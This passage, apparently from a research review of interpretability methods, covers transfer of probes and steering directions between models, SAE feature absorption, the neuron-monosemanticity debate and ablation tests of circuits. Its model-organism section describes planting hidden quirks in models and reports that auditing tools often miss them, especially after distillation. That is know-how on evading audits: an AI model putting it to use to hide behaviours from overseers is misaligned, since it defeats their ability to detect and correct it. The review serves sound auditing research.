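To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example by replacing a list of fruit with a list of pets. They counted a feature as structural if it was active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One feature in GPT-2 small helped to switch off an attention head. After transfer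 to GPT-2 medium, it did the same for one head but also helped to activate attention, which they could not explain.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why such maps might exist. It proposes that models with the same tokenizer and training data draw on one universal set of features, and that each model keeps a lower-dimensional projection of that set. If two models use the same features at the same strengths, a linear map connects them. In the paper's example, a direction for dogs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model made a 9-billion-parameter one continue a passage about confusion by mentioning a dog-catcher and fleas.

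On this account, tools can be built from a small model only for the features it has. Chen and colleagues suspect that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific meanings. If so, an auditor could reuse a small model's probe for something both models represent, but could not use the small model to find what else the larger one has learned.

### What the map was fitted on

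Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, covering all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. One tool was a correctness direction, built from 50 questions by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right one. To answer a new multiple-choice question, the researchers picked the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. Another was a probe for whether a film review is positive.

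They kept the tools fixed and varied the texts used to fit the map. The first two columns give recovery on science questions (the ARC-Challenge benchmark) and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column gives the sentiment probe's accuracy. For comparison, the targets' own probes were 89.5 percent accurate.

| Texts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
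|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled texts from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Control: a random direction sent through the ordinary-question map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A negative number means that the model did worse than without any tool. The map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered little on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction works on a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted on questions alone, so it contains no information about how the two models represent such pairs.

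Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score, roughly the share of a tool's direction that lies where the map's training texts vary. Suppose the tool's direction is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the training texts vary only in the first coordinate. The map can translate the 3, but the texts give no information about how to translate the 4, so coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. Across more than 16,000 runs, tools with higher coverage recovered more of the native effect. Armstrong and colleagues also use coverage to explain earlier reports that maps fitted on one subject fail on another.

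Sadeghi and Becker found that probes, which read a concept, usually carried over better than steering directions, which change it. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering directions had only 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The text used to fit the maps between models may explain part of this gap. The maps were fitted on Wikipedia and explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent in text about the two concepts. Armstrong and colleagues tested one steering direction, which makes a model decline harmless requests. It recovered 54 percent of the native effect with the general map and 102 percent once the map's training texts included relevant ones.

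The probes' advantage also depends on the scale used to measure it. Sadeghi and Becker measured how often a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The target's own probes got this right 96 to 98 percent of the time. So close to the maximum, a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the two kinds of text while its score barely drops. On a scale without a maximum, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent of that ability and beat steering in 9 of 12 comparisons. By the criteria the researchers set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

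Other tests across families have been less encouraging. Agarwal (2026) carried steering directions between five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 71.0 percent for carried directions, 68.0 percent for the models' own and 65.7 percent for a baseline, even with the best strength chosen for each pair. The advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant, and because the baseline did almost as well as the models' own directions, the test provides little evidence about transfer. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tried to send whole activation states between four models. For pairs of similar design, its projection identified the right counterpart 45 to 50 percent of the time, but it concludes that transfer during text generation depends on the architecture.

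The results of Armstrong and colleagues justify an auditor in trying a probe from one model on another when labelled examples are scarce, but not in trusting it unchecked. The coverage score uses only the source model's activations, so it can show that the map is missing something but not that the target model lacks the concept. The averages for correctness also leave out target models whose own direction didn't work. The correctness direction of Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, lowered its accuracy on ARC from 37 to 34 percent. An auditor would need some labelled questions to find this out about an unseen model.

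### How far a rotation goes

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found that a rotation maps directions tied to single words from one model to another better than the retests of the Platonic representation hypothesis might suggest. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

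For each of 56 pairs of language models from different families, researchers fitted a rotation on 6,000 words to map one model's word directions onto the other's, then tested it on 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they compared the transferred direction's effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the receiving model's own direction. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers, compared with 0.85 for an unrestricted linear map and zero or below for a rotation fitted on shuffled words. Sadeghi and Becker also found that a rotation transferred probes about as well as their more flexible maps in 10 of 12 cases.

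The same technique changed how an image-processing model described pictures. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, and added it to one half of a picture showing two dogs. Qwen then described an elephant in that half only. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, this worked in 92 percent of tests.

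Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so part of the match could come from its training. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions still worked when transferred either way, but they were only 20 to 23 percent as strong as the receiving model's own. Two-thirds of the increase was shared with related categories, so a direction for one breed of dog partly acted as a direction for dogs in general.

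Even a well-translated direction can have different side effects in another model. When Murphy and Brostow steered two language models towards the same word, each with its own direction, the side effects on other words had a correlation of only about 0.45. An auditor would therefore have to measure the side effects of steering separately in each model.

### Repeating a recipe in each model

Researchers can avoid mapping between models by using the same recipe to build a new direction in each one. A common recipe subtracts the average activation for texts that lack a property from the average for texts that have it. This can succeed in several models even if their coordinates don't correspond at all, so success shows only that each model has some direction that works. That is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a successful mapped transfer would be.

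In Sadeghi and Becker's probes, the rule for choosing one setting carried over between models, but the setting's value did not. They adjusted the difference of averages for how much activations vary among texts of the same class, and had to choose how strongly to smooth that adjustment. In all three models and for both concepts, the best probe had a smoothing strength close to the average variance per dimension, which is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A researcher who had copied the number from Llama to Gemma would have applied almost no smoothing.

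The same recipe can also produce tools of very different quality. In Gemma, the plain difference of averages was nearly useless as a probe, ranking a true answer above a false one only 60 percent of the time, but adding it to the activations still shifted Gemma towards true answers. Armstrong and colleagues found that one recipe for a sentiment probe was 96 percent accurate in Gemma-2-27B and 67 percent accurate in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A well-tried recipe is therefore probably worth running on a new model, but an auditor has to validate each result there with labelled examples.

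### From planted behaviours to ordinary models

Auditing tools face a further transfer problem. To test a tool, researchers need to know what it should find, so they train "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted behaviour, and check whether the tool uncovers it. Success on these models is useful only if the tool would also find behaviours that arose by accident in ordinary training.

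Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether it matters how the behaviour was planted. They trained 61 models from two small base models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. Some models learned their quirk from example conversations, some from synthetic documents that mention it indirectly, and some from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Most of this training followed the usual practice of starting from a finished base model. In a more realistic version, the researchers redid one stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk included in the data.

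A stronger quirk would be easier to find regardless of how the model learned it. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts, usually within 6 percentage points of the realistic version. They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared on other prompts. Then they applied four tools, including the Jacobian lens and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

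Models with the same quirk at the same strength differed widely in how easily the tools exposed it. The realistic version was often among the hardest to expose. Changing only the source of the training data also made a difference, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, made the oracles less accurate in two of eight comparisons and more accurate in two, with little change in the other four.

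The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns the quirk from another model's (the teacher's) responses. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, each from a different base model than its teacher. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3 percent of the time in the students and 5.6 percent in students whose teachers had learned from pairs of responses. The drop may be because the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace in the activations. A student trained on its teacher's ordinary-sounding responses would not pick up that trace.

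A tool's detection rate affects how much an auditor can conclude when it finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a tool that never raises false alarms. If the tool catches 41 percent of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6 percent. If it catches only 5.6 percent, the chance falls only to about 9.5 percent. The auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know which rate applies, because nobody knows how the behaviour would have arisen.

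The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with the one it was trained from, but Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no natural counterpart for this comparison. The models they tested are very small and have harmless quirks, so the exact rates may not hold for deception in a large model. The researchers expect behaviours that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, though they did not test this. They recommend that benchmark developers plant each behaviour in several ways, including distillation, match how strongly the models show it, and not treat any single model's result as meaningful on its own.

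## Audits of single units: whether neurons and learned features have one meaning

Auditors apply probes and steering directions to new models under labels such as "sentiment", which may be inaccurate even in the models where researchers first used them. The names researchers give to neurons and SAE features when describing a circuit may also be inaccurate. To audit a single unit, researchers collect inputs that activate it, describe what these have in common, and test whether the description predicts how the unit responds to other inputs. For several years, much of the field assumed that neurons would usually fail this test and that SAE features would do better. Researchers have since found serious problems with SAE features, and a much-discussed essay from October 2026 argues that the field gave up on neurons too early.

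### How an SAE splits and absorbs concepts

An SAE learns its features by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector x, and the feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on can't be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by the constant λ. Each feature's direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths. Instead of using a penalty, TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero.

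This objective does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that the most concise description of the activations will also use the model's own concepts, but the objective does not guarantee this.

Suppose a model represents cats mostly along one coordinate, with house cats at (1, 0.3) and lions and tigers at (1, −0.3). An SAE with one feature available for cats would point it along (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of about 0.09 on every example. An SAE with two available can point one at each group. The error almost disappears, and the sparsity penalty rises by only about 4 percent because only one of the two features is active at a time. A larger SAE therefore tends to replace "cats" with narrower features, and a still larger one may divide those again, which researchers call feature splitting. The narrow features may be meaningful, but the number of cat features a researcher finds depends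 on the size of the SAE.

Feature absorption is more misleading, because it gives a feature a plausible label that is wrong for some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes it using features for the first letter of a word. Suppose that on the word "short" the activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with one feature for each direction would activate both at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It could instead learn a "short" feature that points halfway between them. That feature alone reconstructs the activation equally well at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty on total strength is lower. The "starts with S" feature must then not activate on "short", although it still activates on most other words that begin with S.

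Chanin and colleagues studied features for first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They trained probes to read the first letter from a model's activations, then looked for words where the probe was right but the corresponding sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature did not activate, and a more specific feature supplied part of the probe's direction instead. They call this absorption. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, for example, a feature for S did not activate on "short". Every language-model SAE they tested showed some absorption, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

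A researcher who labels features by looking at the texts that activate them is unlikely to notice when a feature fails to activate where it should. Every text on the list for the S feature supports the label, and "short" is missing from the list because it doesn't activate the feature. Finding such gaps requires an independent list of cases in which the feature should be active. That list is easy to make for first letters but very hard to make for something like dishonesty.

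### Training the SAE again

Splitting and absorption suggest that an SAE's features depend partly on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this dependence in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same model activations and changing only the random seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features appeared under both seeds. They saw the same kind of disagreement in three language models. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

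Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test than Wang and colleagues, which may be why their result looks worse than the average best correlation of 0.806 that Wang and colleagues found between two sets of SAEs trained on one Pythia model. Wang and colleagues compared features only by when they were active and let several features share a partner, while Paulo and Belrose required one-to-one pairs whose directions closely agreed. Two SAEs can easily have features that respond to similar texts but divide up the activations differently, especially if one splits a concept that the other keeps whole.

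Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat an SAE's features as one useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful. Their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argued that the disagreement comes partly from poor training choices, and that researchers should routinely report how well an SAE's features survive retraining. Their score pairs up the features of two SAEs and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. With suitable training choices, TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached 0.80.

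This is an improvement, but 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, not the share of features that match, and two directions with that similarity are still 37 degrees apart. Consistency is also only a minimum requirement, because the sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the seed. Two SAEs could therefore agree perfectly on an S feature that leaves out "short".

### What SAE features leave out, and what a random network can imitate

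An SAE that explains 90 percent of the variance in a model's activations still has a typical reconstruction error about 32 percent as long as the typical activation vector, measured from the average (the square root of 0.1). Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error in SAEs is predictable, so researchers can't ignore it as random noise. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also struggled mostly with the same tokens as smaller ones. This makes it less likely that the missing part consists only of rare features that a slightly bigger SAE would pick up.

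Low error would not prove that the features are meaningful either. Researchers usually score features with an automated test. One language model writes a label from texts that activate the feature, and another uses the label to guess which new texts will activate it. As a control, researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and common overall scores often failed to distinguish these SAEs from ones trained on the activations of trained transformers.

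That result makes sense because even a random network gives each word its own vector and carries the differences forward. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing about days, and the label will be correct and predict the feature's activity very well. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but an auditor can't identify them from an average score. An auditor can conclude little from a good score without comparing it with the score for a random network of the same design.

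Labels can also oversimplify what a unit responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide to the field, reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to the label. Neurons have a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the explanation of a unit changed with the dataset. A label is in effect a prediction about text the researcher hasn't looked at, including text in other languages or formats, and a few dozen strongly activating examples from one collection are a narrow basis for it.

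### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

The field turned to SAEs because neurons seemed even harder to label. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has now changed his mind about that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for tangled neurons. He calls the argument a working hypothesis.

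Cammarata's best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. When he looked at the familiar images again, he decided that both contain a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. It adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

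The revised label, "V shape", would be a full description if any V of the same size and angle produced the same response. But if the neuron prefers Vs that belong to cats and cars, someone who knew only this label would expect too strong a response to a half-open book. It is also easier to find a common thread in images after seeing them than to predict the next one. The pool table and the dobermann are therefore better evidence than the cats and cars, because "V shape" and a label such as "animal faces and vehicles" lead to different predictions for them.

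Under superposition, different things share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so knowing one tells a researcher nothing about the others. Cammarata proposes more broadly that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one function during training and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself" as well, where those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

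Sometimes the examples look unrelated only because the researcher can't read them. *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes a case from a frontier language model. A neuron that mostly responded to "pr" also responded to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali suggested the same link. An auditor would have labelled this neuron correctly from English text alone, but would have seen no single meaning after looking at a wider range of text without decoding it.

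Cammarata also tested the idea on InceptionV1, the network where the problem first appeared. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable. He retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smallest had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest versions should instead have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

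This is the essay's strongest evidence, because it varies the supposed cause and checks the effect. Superposition does happen in some networks, and the tiny network that stores five features in two dimensions is a clear example, but it is still unknown how often ordinary training produces it. The ratings are also Cammarata's own, and they come from image networks, where researchers had always found units easier to recognise.

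### Counting neurons with one job

For language models, the essay and the reports about it give figures that look like dramatic progress.

| Audit | Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated audit, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata's random sample of 500, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
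| Goodfire's preliminary audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

A pole is one of the two signs of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Poles matter in models such as Qwen because of how their neurons work. In GPT-2, a neuron can be strongly active only in the positive direction. A Qwen neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero:

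a = SiLU(g) × u.

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. The neuron then adds this activation times a fixed vector w to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions, and quite different texts can produce them.

A neuron with one clear job at each pole may have two jobs in total, so counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90 percent of poles had one job, about 81 percent of neurons would have one job at each pole.

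Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of all the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what a rater counts as one thing and on how far down the list of weaker activations the rater goes. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Some of its other activations looked unrelated until he realised that the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. He says he included a single score mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

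Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is important, points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. The two GPT-2 XL figures at least come from the same model, and the gap between them is too large to be sampling error, which for 70 percent of 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way. The difference in standards can explain the gap. The 2023 project scored how closely a language model could reproduce a neuron's activations from a written description, which is a harder test than judging that the neuron has one main meaning. Nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from better tools until someone applies both standards to the same neurons.

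Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata can fairly say that the functions of the "do it yourself" neuron are related and that its history explains them. This makes the list of possible meanings shorter and easier to guess, but someone who sees the neuron active in the middle of a computation still has to find out whether the model is responding to a pair of letters or to home repairs.

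### Testing the descriptions

A more demanding audit tests whether a description predicts what the neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November as the essay's technical companion, reports such tests. (Curt Tigges also led the earlier comparison of circuits in Pythia models, and Cammarata is a co-author.) The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, not the model behind the 90 percent estimate, so the results do not directly confirm that number.

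Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by its function in the model as well as by the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron was mainly about Colorado, with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

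AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the researchers tested in three ways. In one test, a language model given only the description predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison passages were random texts, which makes the task fairly easy. A description that said "US states" would separate a passage about Denver from random text almost as well as one that said "Colorado". Comparing it with passages about Utah would be a better check.

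In the next, harder test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values that a language model had predicted, token by token, from a description of the neuron. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The figure covers only strong activations, but it shows that the descriptions capture much of how strongly a neuron responds, as well as when it responds.

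In the last test, a language model wrote new text based on the neurons' descriptions, and the neurons responded to it more strongly than to anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions hold beyond the examples they came from, because a description that only summarised accidental features of the top examples would be unlikely to produce a stronger response than all of them. However, the test doesn't rule out that a neuron also responds to other things. A text about Colorado could produce the strongest response whether or not the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

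Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output rather than at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and an author of the Gospels, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

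Part of this consistency follows from the network's design. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so it can't add "John" in one sentence and something unrelated in the next, unless it switches sign or later layers use the vector differently. Shone and Dunlap needed experiments to show that the vector usually stands for one recognisable concept. Their result doesn't make the input side any less ambiguous. Someone who learns that the neuron added "John" would still have to look at other neurons to find out which John is meant.

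### How many neurons a prediction needs

Accurate labels on every neuron would still be hard to use if each prediction involved too many neurons. Tigges and colleagues report encouraging results from their mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks the MLP blocks (the experts) that process each token. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer (about 7.8 percent) and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

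*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), published by a team under the pseudonym inneratom-ai, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and reached a less favorable conclusion. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token. The number rose with model size in all four families of dense models (those without a mixture of experts), though in Granite only by a factor of 1.4.

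The same team argues that the figure for Goodfire's model is too low. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share kept under Goodfire's rule was about 18 percent, and ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 percent.

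The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly text about chemistry, that expert's neurons will all seem to be about chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The team has not run this check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may differ because that model's router depends much less on which token it receives. This is the team's first post on the forum, and they invite Goodfire to point out mistakes, so other researchers should repeat the measurements before anyone relies heavily on them.

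Explaining a single choice, such as why a model predicted "Rome" rather than "Milan", may also take far fewer neurons than these counts suggest. The counts measure what it takes to keep the model's predictions almost intact across ordinary text, which requires everything the model does on each token, including grammar, style and topic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing the circuits behind such choices.

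### Legible parts in illegible combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one meaning by the strictest standard. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers could understand some of what a neuron does without ever being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The neuron for pointed objects might have a sinister role when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and an auditor couldn't learn this from either label. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Most of those pairs presumably have no particular meaning, but an auditor can't identify the exceptions from a list of single neurons.

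Other critics think the essay says little about how much researchers understand overall. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right because they count different things, just as a person could know what 90 percent of the words in a legal code mean without knowing how a court would decide a case.

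Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. But he argues that neurons get easier to identify as researchers go, because each one they identify restricts what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore expects that mapping a whole network may be easier than isolating a vague concept such as deception from a pool of unlabelled neurons. He calls the most ambitious version of this idea highly speculative, but others can test it by checking whether researchers explain new neurons faster and more accurately as they map more of a model.

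A complete map of one model might be little use for the next, because very few neurons in the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared had counterparts in models trained from other random seeds. If about 70 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, and retraining would change its neurons as much as it changed those in the smaller models, then most of its interpretable neurons are specific to that training run. Recursive generalization may explain this, since a neuron that starts with "iy" could branch towards home repairs in one run and something else in another, though nobody seems to have tested it. Model size also matters, because a researcher who had labelled the single car neuron in a small version of Cammarata's InceptionV1 would find several narrower neurons in its place in a large one.

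## Ablation experiments: whether a circuit accounts for a task

To find out which neurons a model needs to add two numbers or choose between two names, researchers propose a circuit for the task, remove parts of the model and see how its answers change. Accurate labels for every neuron would not show which ones are needed. Recent experiments suggest that a circuit can do well on the usual versions of this test and still be a poor explanation, because the same parts may matter just as much for unrelated tasks, or slightly different examples may lead to a different circuit.

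### Four tests of a circuit

A circuit is necessary if the model fails at the task without it, and sufficient if it can do the task without the rest of the model. It is consistent if the model relies on much the same parts for different examples of the task, and specific if removing it harms this task more than others. A circuit can have some of these properties without the rest. If a model has two separate routes to an answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A head that every computation depends on is necessary for the task but not specific to it.

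*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, measures consistency by extracting a circuit for each example. Suppose the circuits for three addition problems are {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. If the task's circuit includes every part that appears in at least half of these circuits, it is {a, b, c}. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. This share is 3/4 for two of the problems and 2/4 for the other, so reuse is 0.67.

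Suppose another task has the circuit {a, b, h}. The two circuits share two of their four distinct parts, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. If addition depends mostly on a and b, removing either circuit will harm it about equally. Li and Subramani measure the difference in harm with a specificity gap. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is only 5 points.

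### How faithfulness became a contested measure

Researchers usually test sufficiency by measuring faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use a common version of the score. Take the prompts "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and let M be the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. The score is

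faithfulness = (change in M in the circuit) / (change in M in the full model).

Changing "books" to "book" might raise M from −0.6 to 0.6 in the full model, a change of 1.2. To test the circuit alone, researchers make the same word change but keep everything outside the circuit at its activations for "books". If M then rises only to 0.36, a change of 0.96, faithfulness is 0.96 / 1.2 = 0.8.

Because faithfulness divides by the full model's change in M, a harmless error can produce a very poor score. If M changes by 0.02 in the full model and by 0.10 in the circuit, faithfulness is 5, although the circuit is off by only 0.08. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on individual prompts tend to occur when the full model's change is small, so they consider most of this variation benign.

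Ablation tests can also make a part seem unnecessary when the model normally relies on it, because other parts may take over. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task about John and Mary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this circuit included backup heads, which stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main name movers.

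*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews several critiques from 2024. Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, and that a circuit can score well on average but still fail on individual inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Shi and colleagues proposed formal statistical tests, and many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

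Researchers can also test a larger circuit than the one they report. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head 3 to head 9. In many studies, researchers leave all of head 3's outgoing connections intact when they run the circuit, including those the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

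### Circuits for six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani asked whether circuits are also consistent and specific. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B.

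Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every part, so the researchers used two faster methods to estimate each part's effect. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a part's activation between two prompts by the average slope of the output with respect to that activation. Relevance patching (RelP) is similar but computes the slope under modified rules that, for example, treat attention weights as fixed. The researchers kept the top 10 percent of the parts for each example and set the threshold for the task's circuit at 50 percent.

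With EAP-IG, component circuits had a median reuse of 88.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for neuron circuits. Neuron circuits had higher specificity. The table gives averages over all tasks and models. The necessity score accounts for the harm from ablating a random set of parts of the same size, so a score near 0 means the circuit mattered little more than the random set.

| Parts in the circuit | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
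|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
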